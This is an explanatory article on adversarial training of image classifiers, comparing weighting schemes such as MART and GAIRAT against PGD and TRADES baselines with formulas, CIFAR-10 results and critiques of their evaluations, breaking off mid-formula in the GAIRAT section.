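# Weighting adversarial training examples by how well the model classifies their clean originals

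## Adversarial training and the case for unequal weights

Adversarial training trains neural networks, most often image classifiers, to resist inputs altered to cause mistakes. A network that labels photographs almost perfectly can fail on copies whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered copy is called an adversarial example, and the original is called a clean, or natural, example. Adversarial training repeatedly generates adversarial examples from the training images and fits the network to them.

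Standard adversarial training gives every training image equal weight. Since 2020, several research groups have proposed giving more weight to hard examples, meaning those whose clean originals the network misclassifies, classifies with low confidence, or misclassifies after a very small perturbation. Four such schemes, MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR, change the weights but keep the basic training procedure.

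### The threat model and the objective

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make. For a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual threat model lets the attacker replace a clean image $x$ with any image $x'$ in the set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

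The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, and the set is an L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$. Image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, and this radius lets all the numbers in the image change at the same time, each by up to eight levels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast training against such an attacker as a min-max problem. For $n$ training examples with images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ it reads

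$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $f_\theta(x')$ for its output, and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x')$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. On a clean example, $p_y(x)$ is the clean confidence, which several weighting schemes use. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. If training could drive the whole expression close to zero, no permitted change to a training image would fool the network.

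Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each. They found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than theirs. The conjecture matters because much of the evidence for weighting came from tests with this one attack.

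### One attack step and one training update

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\right).$$

For example, a colour value might be 100 in the clean image and 103 after a random start inside the ball. A backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. If the derivative is positive, a brighter value means a higher loss, so the attack adds the step size $\alpha$, commonly two levels, to reach 105. The attack uses only the sign of the derivative. If the sign stays positive, the next two steps give 107 and 109. Since 109 is nine levels from the original and outside the ball, the projection $\Pi$ returns the value to 108. The attack updates every other value in the image in the same way at the same time. PGD-10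 takes ten such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty.

For one training update, the program draws a batch of perhaps 128 clean examples and runs PGD-10 on each with the parameters held fixed. It then treats the results as ordinary training images, computing the gradient of their average loss with respect to $\theta$ and moving $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction. This gradient ignores how $x'$ itself depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, justifies the omission if the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Each update changes the parameters, so the next batch needs fresh attacks, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

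### TRADES

That cost estimate comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who also proposed the main alternative to the plain objective. A network can fail on an attacked example because it already misclassifies the clean version, or because it classifies the clean version correctly but a boundary between classes runs within distance $\epsilon$. The robust error is exactly the sum of these two errors. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

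$$-\log p_y(x) \; + \; \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean example. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$, which is zero when the clean and adversarial predictions agree and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues write this term with a general loss function. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the KL divergence with the two predictions in the opposite order, which the original formulation permits.

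Only the clean term uses the true label. The KL term penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the clean and adversarial images, whether or not those predictions are correct, and the constant $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. On a small network, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%. MART later applied its weights to a similar KL term.

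### Data, networks and test attacks

Those figures, like most in this literature, are for CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 pixels square and is stored as 3,072 numbers. Researchers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. The small network is usually ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The large one is a WideResNet such as WRN-34-10, with 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

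Natural accuracy is accuracy on clean test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a named attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20 for an adversarially trained wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The same architecture reached 95.2% natural accuracy when they trained it on clean images alone.

Naming the attack is essential when reporting robust accuracy, because an attack reveals only the failures it finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this point formally. The loss measured with any attack is at most the true worst-case loss, so robust accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on true robustness, and a weak attack sets that bound too high.

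PGD has a specific weakness that bears on weighting too. Let $z_k$ be the network's logits, the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \nabla z_k.$$

When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. Computer arithmetic may round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD barely lowered the model's accuracy until they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change how the model classifies any input. This is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are uninformative.

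The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids part of the problem by working on logits directly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares seven attack objectives, including the difference between two logits. In robustness tests, "CW" commonly means PGD steps that increase $\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y$, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

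- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a rescaled logit difference, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all.

The first three are white-box attacks, with full access to the network. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is black-box and only submits images and reads the predicted probabilities. It starts with random vertical stripes, then tries square patches of altered colour at random positions, keeping each one only if it brings the network closer to an error. SPSA, the attack that Uesato and colleagues favoured, also needs only outputs, but uses them to estimate a gradient. It draws a random vector $v$ of plus and minus ones, compares the loss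 at $x + \delta v$ with the loss at $x - \delta v$, and averages the resulting slopes over many draws.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and lower by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. A weighting scheme's gain of two or three points under PGD is therefore weak evidence of better robustness without AutoAttack results as well.

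### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on test data, or at least do not get worse, as training continues, but adversarially trained ones can get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error on test images under a 10-step PGD attack. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial training examples kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, with the error rising from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN.

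The remedy was early stopping. When Rice and colleagues used the network saved at its best epoch, plain PGD training matched the published result for TRADES, with 43.2% robust error against 43.4%. TRADES had also relied on an early checkpoint, and in their rerun its error rose to 50.6% when training continued to the end. None of the regularization or data augmentation methods they tried significantly beat early stopping on its own, except augmentation with extra unlabelled images.

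Croce and Hein's evaluations support the same conclusion under a stronger attack. The models below weight every training example equally and are the natural baselines for any weighted scheme of that period.

| CIFAR-10 model | Natural accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
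| Early-stopped PGD training, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

In the same 2020 evaluation the highest figure on CIFAR-10 at this radius was 59.53%, for a model that had additional training data.

Papers on weighting therefore report results at both the "best" and the "last" checkpoint. If a weighting method helps only at the last checkpoint, it may just be reducing overfitting, which early stopping already does.

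### Giving each example a weight

The weighted objective changes the min-max problem by one factor. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), the paper that introduced GAIRAT, writes it as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(f_\theta(x'_i), y_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,$$

where $x'_i$ is the adversarial example that the attack found for example $i$. The attack itself stays as before. Since the weights average 1, whatever one example gains the others lose. Without that condition, doubling all the weights would act much like doubling the learning rate.

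Designing such a scheme requires three choices. The first is the score, which measures how hard an example is. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to cause a misclassification, MAIL uses a difference between class probabilities, MART uses clean confidence, and VIR combines clean confidence with the divergence between the clean and adversarial predictions. The second is the function that turns scores into weights. Its steepness controls the weight disparity, the extent to which the largest weights exceed the smallest, so a steep function and a nearly flat one can produce very different training from the same scores. The third is the loss term that the weight multiplies. GAIRAT weights an example's entire adversarial cross-entropy, while MART weights only a KL term.

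The same formula can appear in an example's weight or in the loss, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) include a KL divergence in the VIR weight, but use only its value, not its gradient. There it only increases the weight on another loss, whereas in TRADES the KL divergence is part of the loss and training reduces it directly.

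The published schemes differ in several of these choices at once, so comparing the final accuracies of two schemes rarely shows which choice caused the difference.

### Why hard examples might deserve more weight

GAIRAT made the fullest case for unequal weights in 2020, and MAIL built on the same premise in 2021 with a different score. The case consists of three claims about how adversarial training goes wrong. These are best read as hypotheses, since each could be true even if weighting is not the solution.

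One argument for unequal weights is that networks are too small to fit all their adversarial examples, so they should use their capacity near the class boundaries, where fitting an example moves the boundary most. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which can fit clean training data completely, were still far from zero error on adversarial training examples after 100 epochs of adversarial training. Adding many more parameters reduced that error only modestly. With a perturbation radius of 16/255, even the error on clean training images hardly reached zero.

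The measurements are solid, and they agree with what Mądry and colleagues saw in 2017, when very small networks trained against PGD collapsed into predicting a single class. The theoretical support is weaker, because volume is a poor guide to how hard a neighbourhood is to fit, and the paper also gets the volume wrong. It gives the neighbourhood to be smoothed a volume of order $(1+\epsilon)^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which would be enormous, but an L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ has volume $(2\epsilon)^d$, which is vanishingly small for $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 3,072 dimensions.

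The idea that adversarially trained networks lack capacity is also in tension with robust overfitting. A network that lacks capacity should underfit, yet these networks overfit, and Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network did not remove the effect. Both can be true if the network uses its limited capacity on the wrong examples. We can't identify those examples from limited capacity alone, since it could equally be a reason to give up on the hardest ones.

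An overlapping group of researchers had argued something close to that in the same year. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observed that a full PGD attack can carry an example deep into the region of another class, so that the two classes mix inside the network and become hard to separate. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack as soon as it succeeds, or a few steps later. It therefore weakens the adversarial examples that GAIRAT emphasizes. In the GAIRAT experiments on WRN-32-10, at the best checkpoint, friendly training raised natural accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2%. It lowered accuracy by less than a point under PGD-20, but by about five points under a stronger version of PGD with restarts.

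The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between easy and hard examples late in training. It recorded how many PGD steps were needed to make the network misclassify each training image at every epoch of standard adversarial training. The number of images that withstood the attack jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 30 and kept rising afterwards. The paper argues that this growing majority of easy examples comes to dominate the updates, so the network repeats what it has already learned and the few remaining hard examples have too little influence.

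The timing fits this explanation, but it would fit others too. Any training run that lowers its training loss will turn hard examples into easy ones, and a cut in the learning rate speeds that up whether or not it also causes overfitting. An experiment by the designers is more informative. When they switched on unequal weights from epoch 31, robust test error was lower and robust training error was higher than with equal weights, which is the pattern expected from less overfitting. However, they measured both errors with PGD, so the result is open to the same doubt as any other gain under PGD.

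The remaining claim explains why the loss cannot replace the weights. In ordinary training, a large loss marks an example as misclassified or close to a boundary. In adversarial training, the network learns from the worst inputs the attack can find, and so learns to prevent large losses in general. The losses then no longer separate important examples from unimportant ones very well. The GAIRAT paper calls this the blocking effect. As an invented example, suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one clean image and 0.60 on another. The clean losses are 0.01 and 0.51, a ratio of about fifty. If the attack lowers the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.30, the adversarial losses are 0.80 and 1.20, a ratio of only 1.5. A score that doesn't depend on the adversarial loss could restore the distinction. But this supports unequal weights only if the distinction helps a network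 generalize, and large losses can equally come from mislabelled or atypical images, which a network can only memorize.

### Support vectors, boosting and focal loss

Emphasis on hard examples is much older than adversarial training. A support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training points on or inside a margin around it, because the hinge loss is zero for points farther away on the correct side. AdaBoost, an algorithm from 1995, trains a sequence of simple classifiers and combines them in a weighted vote. After training each classifier, it raises the weights of the examples that classifier got wrong, so that the next one focuses on them. AdaBoost is also a warning, because it performs poorly on noisy data, where examples with wrong labels keep being misclassified and gaining weight. Its successor BrownBoost stops trying to fit examples that are repeatedly misclassified. In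 a vote, the other classifiers can also compensate for one trained too heavily on unusual examples, whereas adversarial training produces a single network.

Focal loss is the most closely related method. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) addresses detectors that examine many candidate regions of an image. Nearly all of these regions are easy background, and their combined loss outweighs the loss from the rest. This diagnosis matches GAIRAT's account of late training. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at $p_y = 0.9$ keeps one hundredth of its loss, while one at $p_y = 0.5$ or below keeps at least a quarter. Unlike GAIRAT, focal loss measures hardness by the same probability that enters the loss. The blocking effect, if real, would make that probability less useful in adversarial training.

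Even without weights, examples have unequal influence on training. The gradient formula given above for attacks also holds for the network's parameters, and its coefficients shrink in proportion to $1-p_y(x')$. An adversarial example that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.95 has a factor of 0.05. One with probability 0.2 has a factor of 0.8, which is sixteen times as large. In a batch of 90 of these easy examples and 10 of the hard ones, the factors add up to 4.5 for the easy group and 8 for the hard group, so the hard examples already contribute most of the gradient, assuming that the logits' own gradients are of similar size. If the easy examples had probability 0.90 instead, their total would be 9, slightly more than the hard group's. Whether easy examples dominate therefore depends on how confidently the network classifies them under attack. With the easy examples at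 0.95, giving the hard ones six times the weight raises the ratio of a hard example's influence to an easy one's from 16 to 96.

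## Weighting by the chance of misclassifying the clean input (MART)

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, is the oldest of the four schemes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the definition of an adversarial example assumes the network classifies the clean image correctly and fails after a small change, but standard adversarial training also attacks images that the network already misclassifies. They asked whether these misclassified images matter as much for robustness as the others, and whether they need different treatment.

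### The subset experiment

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and the usual radius of 8/255. It reached about 87% accuracy on the clean training images. They put the 13% that it misclassified, roughly 6,500 images, in one subset and an equal number of correctly classified images in another. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated one subset and keeping standard PGD-10 training for all other images. One change replaced PGD-10 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single large step. They plot test accuracy under PGD-20 as training curves and describe the differences only in words.

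| Change to the subset | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, clean images only | Drastic drop in robustness | Slight effect |
| FGSM in place of PGD-10 | Almost no effect | Some loss of robustness |
| Extra KL term in the loss | Significant gain | Smaller gain |

The misclassified images need some perturbation, but a weak perturbation works about as well as a strong one, and the choice of loss matters more. MART therefore keeps the standard attack and changes only the loss.

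Most of the correctly classified images in the experiment were probably easy, so the comparison doesn't separate misclassified images from ones that are merely hard. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, came closer to testing this distinction by using correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could make the model misclassify. Weakening or removing the perturbations on those images barely changed robustness. This gives some support to MART's focus on misclassified images, although the baseline in this test already left misclassified images unperturbed.

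The other limitation is that the unperturbed images stayed in the training set. Robustness may have dropped because the network fitted 6,500 difficult clean images without being trained to resist perturbations of them, and not because it lost useful adversarial examples. Removing the subset altogether would have tested its value better. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that pruning hard examples makes networks more robust.

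### From counting errors to a loss

MART starts from a count of errors. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the network predicts, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The risk for one example is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x') \ne y] \; + \; \mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne h(x')] \cdot \mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y].$$

The first term counts errors under attack. The product adds a penalty when the attack changes the prediction, but only if the clean prediction was already wrong. A correctly classified image doesn't need this penalty, because any change to its prediction is an error that the first term already counts. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, training it to classify that image correctly under attack may be too hard, and keeping its prediction stable is an easier target.

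Indicators are flat almost everywhere, so they give gradient descent nothing to follow. Wang and colleagues replaced each one with a smooth function:

$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) \; + \; \lambda \, \big(1 - p_y(x)\big) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big).$$

Both terms use the same adversarial example $x'$, which PGD generates using the ordinary cross-entropy. The constant $\lambda$ is 5 in the main experiments and 6 in the ablations. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger here but weaker in the TRADES formula above.

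### The boosted cross-entropy

BCE here stands for boosted cross-entropy, not the binary cross-entropy that usually has the same abbreviation. It adds a margin term to the cross-entropy on the adversarial example:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) = -\log p_y(x') \; - \; \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big).$$

The margin term depends on the most probable wrong class. Suppose the true class has probability 0.5 under attack, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. If one wrong class has probability 0.4, the margin term adds 0.51. If nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally, it adds only 0.06. The margin term also doubles the gradient that pushes down the logit of the most probable wrong class, from $p_k$ to $2p_k$. The CW attack raises this same logit.

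The boost at most doubles the loss. The most likely wrong class has probability at most $1 - p_y(x')$, so the margin term is never larger than the cross-entropy. The two are equal when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. This is always the case with only two classes, so BCE is then exactly twice the cross-entropy. Because the boost increases the adversarial loss, it also changes the balance between that loss and the KL term, which complicates any comparison between the boosted and ordinary versions.

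### The weight on the KL term

The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ replaces the indicator for a misclassified clean image. If we drew a class at random from the network's predicted probabilities, this would be the chance of drawing a wrong one. It is therefore the expected value of the indicator under such a draw. With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, and leaving exact ties aside:

| Clean confidence $p_y(x)$ | Yes-or-no indicator | Weight $1 - p_y(x)$ | Multiplier on the KL term |
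|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The middle row shows that the substitution is only a rough approximation. An image with clean confidence 0.5 is correctly classified but keeps half the penalty. An image with confidence 0.4 has a weight of 0.6 whether it is classified correctly or not, which depends on whether another class exceeds 0.4. But the weight changes smoothly as an image crosses the decision boundary, so a tiny parameter update can't switch the penalty on or off.

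The weight multiplies only the KL term, so every adversarial example keeps its full boosted cross-entropy. The weight never exceeds 1, so it can only reduce the KL penalty. *A3T* (2022), which proposes a different treatment of misclassified examples, describes the effect as lowering the impact of correctly classified examples.

In an invented example with three classes, an easy image has clean probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, with the true class first, and the attack changes them to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A hard image goes from 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.24 for the easy image and only 0.03 for the hard one, whose prediction was already wrong and changed little. With $\lambda = 5$ and no weights, the penalties would be 1.20 and 0.16. MART's weights of 0.10 and 0.90 reduce them to 0.12 and 0.14. The ninefold difference in weight only makes the two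 penalties about equal, almost entirely by reducing the one on the easy image. The boosted cross-entropy, which has no weight, is 0.87 for the easy image and 4.20 for the hard one.

The weight is also part of what training optimizes. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\big[(1-p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}\big] = (1-p_y(x))\,\nabla \mathrm{KL} \; - \; \mathrm{KL}\;\nabla p_y(x).$$

A descent step therefore also raises clean confidence, and raises it most for images whose predictions change most under attack. The weight is the only part of the loss that links the clean image to its true label, because MART drops the clean cross-entropy term that TRADES has. Treating the weight as a constant would remove this effect.

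MART concentrates the KL penalty on misclassified images, but *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) warns that matching clean and adversarial predictions may do harm when the clean prediction is wrong. For these images, the boosted cross-entropy pulls the adversarial prediction towards the true class, while the KL term pulls it towards the wrong class that the network gave the clean image. *A3T* describes the result as filling the space around such an image with samples of both classes. The conflict may not last, because the KL term also falls if the clean prediction moves towards the adversarial one. Robust accuracy counts a test image as a failure if the network misclassifies the clean version, so making a wrong prediction stable can only help through its effect on other images.

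### Reported gains and later re-tests

On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, the 2020 paper reported these accuracies:

| Training method | Natural | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

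MART led TRADES under PGD-20 by 4.2 points at the last checkpoint but by only 2.2 at the best checkpoint, so about half of its final lead came from resistance to robust overfitting. The rest was an improvement under PGD at similar natural accuracy. MART also worked with extra unlabelled images that were labelled by another network. With 500,000 of these images, a WRN-28-10 trained with MART reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for a method based on the TRADES loss, but the MART model's natural accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

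On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues reported that MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20 and 54.87% under CW, compared with 50.25% and 48.29% for TRADES. The CW figure for MART is odd even within the paper, because it is higher than MART's best CW result on the much larger WRN-34-10, while standard training and TRADES both gained about four points or more from the larger network.

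Two later groups retrained MART on ResNet-18 and got lower accuracy under attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 53.72% under PGD-20 and 49.68% under CW. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 52.12% under PGD-20, 48.25% under CW and 45.88% under AutoAttack. Different training settings could explain some of the drop, but accuracy fell by five to seven points under CW and only two to three and a half under PGD-20.

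The original paper checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, and found that it lowered accuracy no further than PGD did. This makes severe masking unlikely but doesn't rule out stronger attacks. In the 2026 re-test, accuracy was six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so PGD-20 overstates MART's robustness.

### How much comes from the weight

The ablations in the 2020 paper used ResNet-18 and measured robustness under PGD-20. Removing the weight, the KL term or both lowered robustness significantly. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after about epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary one also lowered robustness substantially throughout training. Applying the boosted loss to clean images instead of adversarial ones led to severe overfitting. These results are also presented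 as curves, and they don't show whether the weight or the boosted loss contributed more.

Removing MART's weights in the ablation also makes the KL penalty stronger overall, because the weights average less than 1. If the model's confidence in the correct class averages 0.7 on clean images, the average multiplier rises from 1.8 to 6 when $\lambda = 6$. The unweighted version may have done worse because its penalty was too strong, not because it treated all images alike. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so MART's weights all start near 0.9 and fall as the network becomes more confident. A fairer control would give all images the same weight and lower it during training to match the average of MART's weights. The paper did vary $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50, and MART was more robust and more stable than TRADES across that range, but it didn't test the equal-weight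 version of MART at these different values.

Wang and colleagues also applied the weighted KL term to 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, chosen at random, and robustness rose steadily with the share. They took this as support for treating misclassified and correctly classified images differently. Because the images were chosen at random, the result supports only the weighted term as a whole.

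Work on certified robustness offers a cleaner measurement, because a weak attack can't inflate certified accuracy. A certificate proves that no change within the radius can alter the network's prediction, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added MART's weighted KL term to COLT, a training method that searches for adversarial examples inside provable bounds, layer by layer. It kept COLT's own loss and left out MART's boosted cross-entropy.

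They had first tried training the network to keep its own wrong prediction around each misclassified image. This improved certified robustness markedly, but accuracy on clean images fell far below COLT's. The KL term was a compromise that did not change the training labels. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 58.6% for COLT, 60.8% with equal weights on the KL term and 62.8% with MART's weights, so the weights account for about two of the four points gained. Natural accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. At 8/255, the full method raised certified accuracy from 26.7% to 29.8% and lowered natural accuracy from 51.3% to 47.6%.

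This is the best evidence that the weight has an effect without the boosted loss. But it comes from a four-layer network, and the comparison with equal weights may have the same problem of overall strength as MART's ablation.

### Five kinds of example in fast adversarial training

MART divides clean images by whether the network classifies them correctly. Research on fast adversarial training refined that division by also considering the prediction under attack. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step to save time, and it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network still resists FGSM but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, studied this with a division into five cases, which Gui and colleagues developed further:

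| Case | Clean prediction | Prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Wrong | The same wrong class |
| 4 | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 | Wrong | A different wrong class |

Case 4 can occur because a single large step can overshoot, so that an attack meant to raise the loss corrects a mistake instead. When Gui and colleagues tracked the five cases through a training run, the attack suddenly began to turn most of the misclassified images into correctly classified ones, just as robustness collapsed. The attack had stopped producing difficult inputs, so the network no longer learned anything useful from the attacked images.

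They also repeated a version of MART's subset experiment. As in the 2020 result, leaving the misclassified images unperturbed gave lower robust accuracy than attacking every image. The new finding was that leaving them unperturbed also made fast training more stable.

Another of their experiments dropped adversarial examples according to their loss. Training on all 50,000 ended with 1.23% accuracy under PGD-10. Without the roughly 500 examples whose loss was above 4.5, training did not collapse and ended at 43.71%. Dropping the easier half instead, with losses below 1.5, gave 50.83%. Hard examples were more useful than easy ones, except for the very hardest, which harmed training. MART's weight keeps rising as clean confidence falls, with no point at which it starts to drop. However, the experiment sorted examples by adversarial loss rather than clean confidence, and the collapse it prevented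 is specific to single-step training.

The resulting method, ETA, uses a close relative of MART's term,

$$\lambda \, \tanh\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, \|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\|_2,$$

which measures the distance between the two outputs in place of the KL divergence. For clean confidences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.72, 0.46 and 0.10, slightly less unequal than MART's. Unlike MART, ETA also weights the main adversarial loss, multiplying it by a constant below 1 for correctly classified images. It softens the labels and changes how each attack starts as well, so its results don't isolate the effect of either weight.

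On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ETA reached 56.83% accuracy under PGD-20, about three points more than MART in the same tests. Under CW, ETA scored 49.86% and MART 49.68%. FGSM-MEP scored higher than both under CW, at 50.72%. It is a fast method that starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs, and it does not weight examples by clean confidence.

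## Weighting by how many attack steps an input survives (GAIRAT)

MART measures how hard an image is by the network's prediction on the clean version. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) instead attacks the image and counts the steps needed to make the network misclassify it. Images that need few steps get large weights.

### Counting steps inside the attack

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* adds a counter to PGD and calls the result the geometry value, κ. For a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and an attack of $K$ steps, usually ten, the procedure is:

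1. Set the current input $x'$ to $x$, and set κ to 0.
2. If the network assigns $x'$ to class $y$, add 1 to κ.
3. Take one ordinary PGD step from $x'$, including the projection back into the ball.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until the attack has taken $K$ steps, then return $x'$ and κ.

κ ranges from 0, when the network misclassifies the input at every check, to $K$, when it classifies the input correctly at every check. If the network is right about the clean image and about the inputs after steps one and two, but wrong from step three onwards, the input passes three checks and κ is 3. Keeping this count adds almost no computation, because PGD already runs the network at every step to obtain the gradient, and the same run gives the predicted class.

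The paper describes κ as the least number of steps that PGD needs to cause a misclassification. This is true only if the input stays misclassified after the attack first succeeds. If a later step restores the correct class, κ starts rising again and ends up too high. Lines 2 and 3 also run the check before the step, so the procedure never tests the input it returns. An image that is first misclassified at the tenth and last step gets κ = 10, the same as an image that is never misclassified.

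### Why the count stands in for distance

Each PGD step changes a colour value by at most $\alpha$, so an image near the decision boundary should cross it after a few steps. The paper approximates an image's distance from the boundary as $\kappa \times \alpha$.

Clean confidence lacks part of this information. It says how much the output would have to change, but not how quickly a perturbation changes it. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, use a known bound that separates the two. If the network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its prediction cannot change within a distance of

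$$\frac{p_a - p_b}{2L},$$

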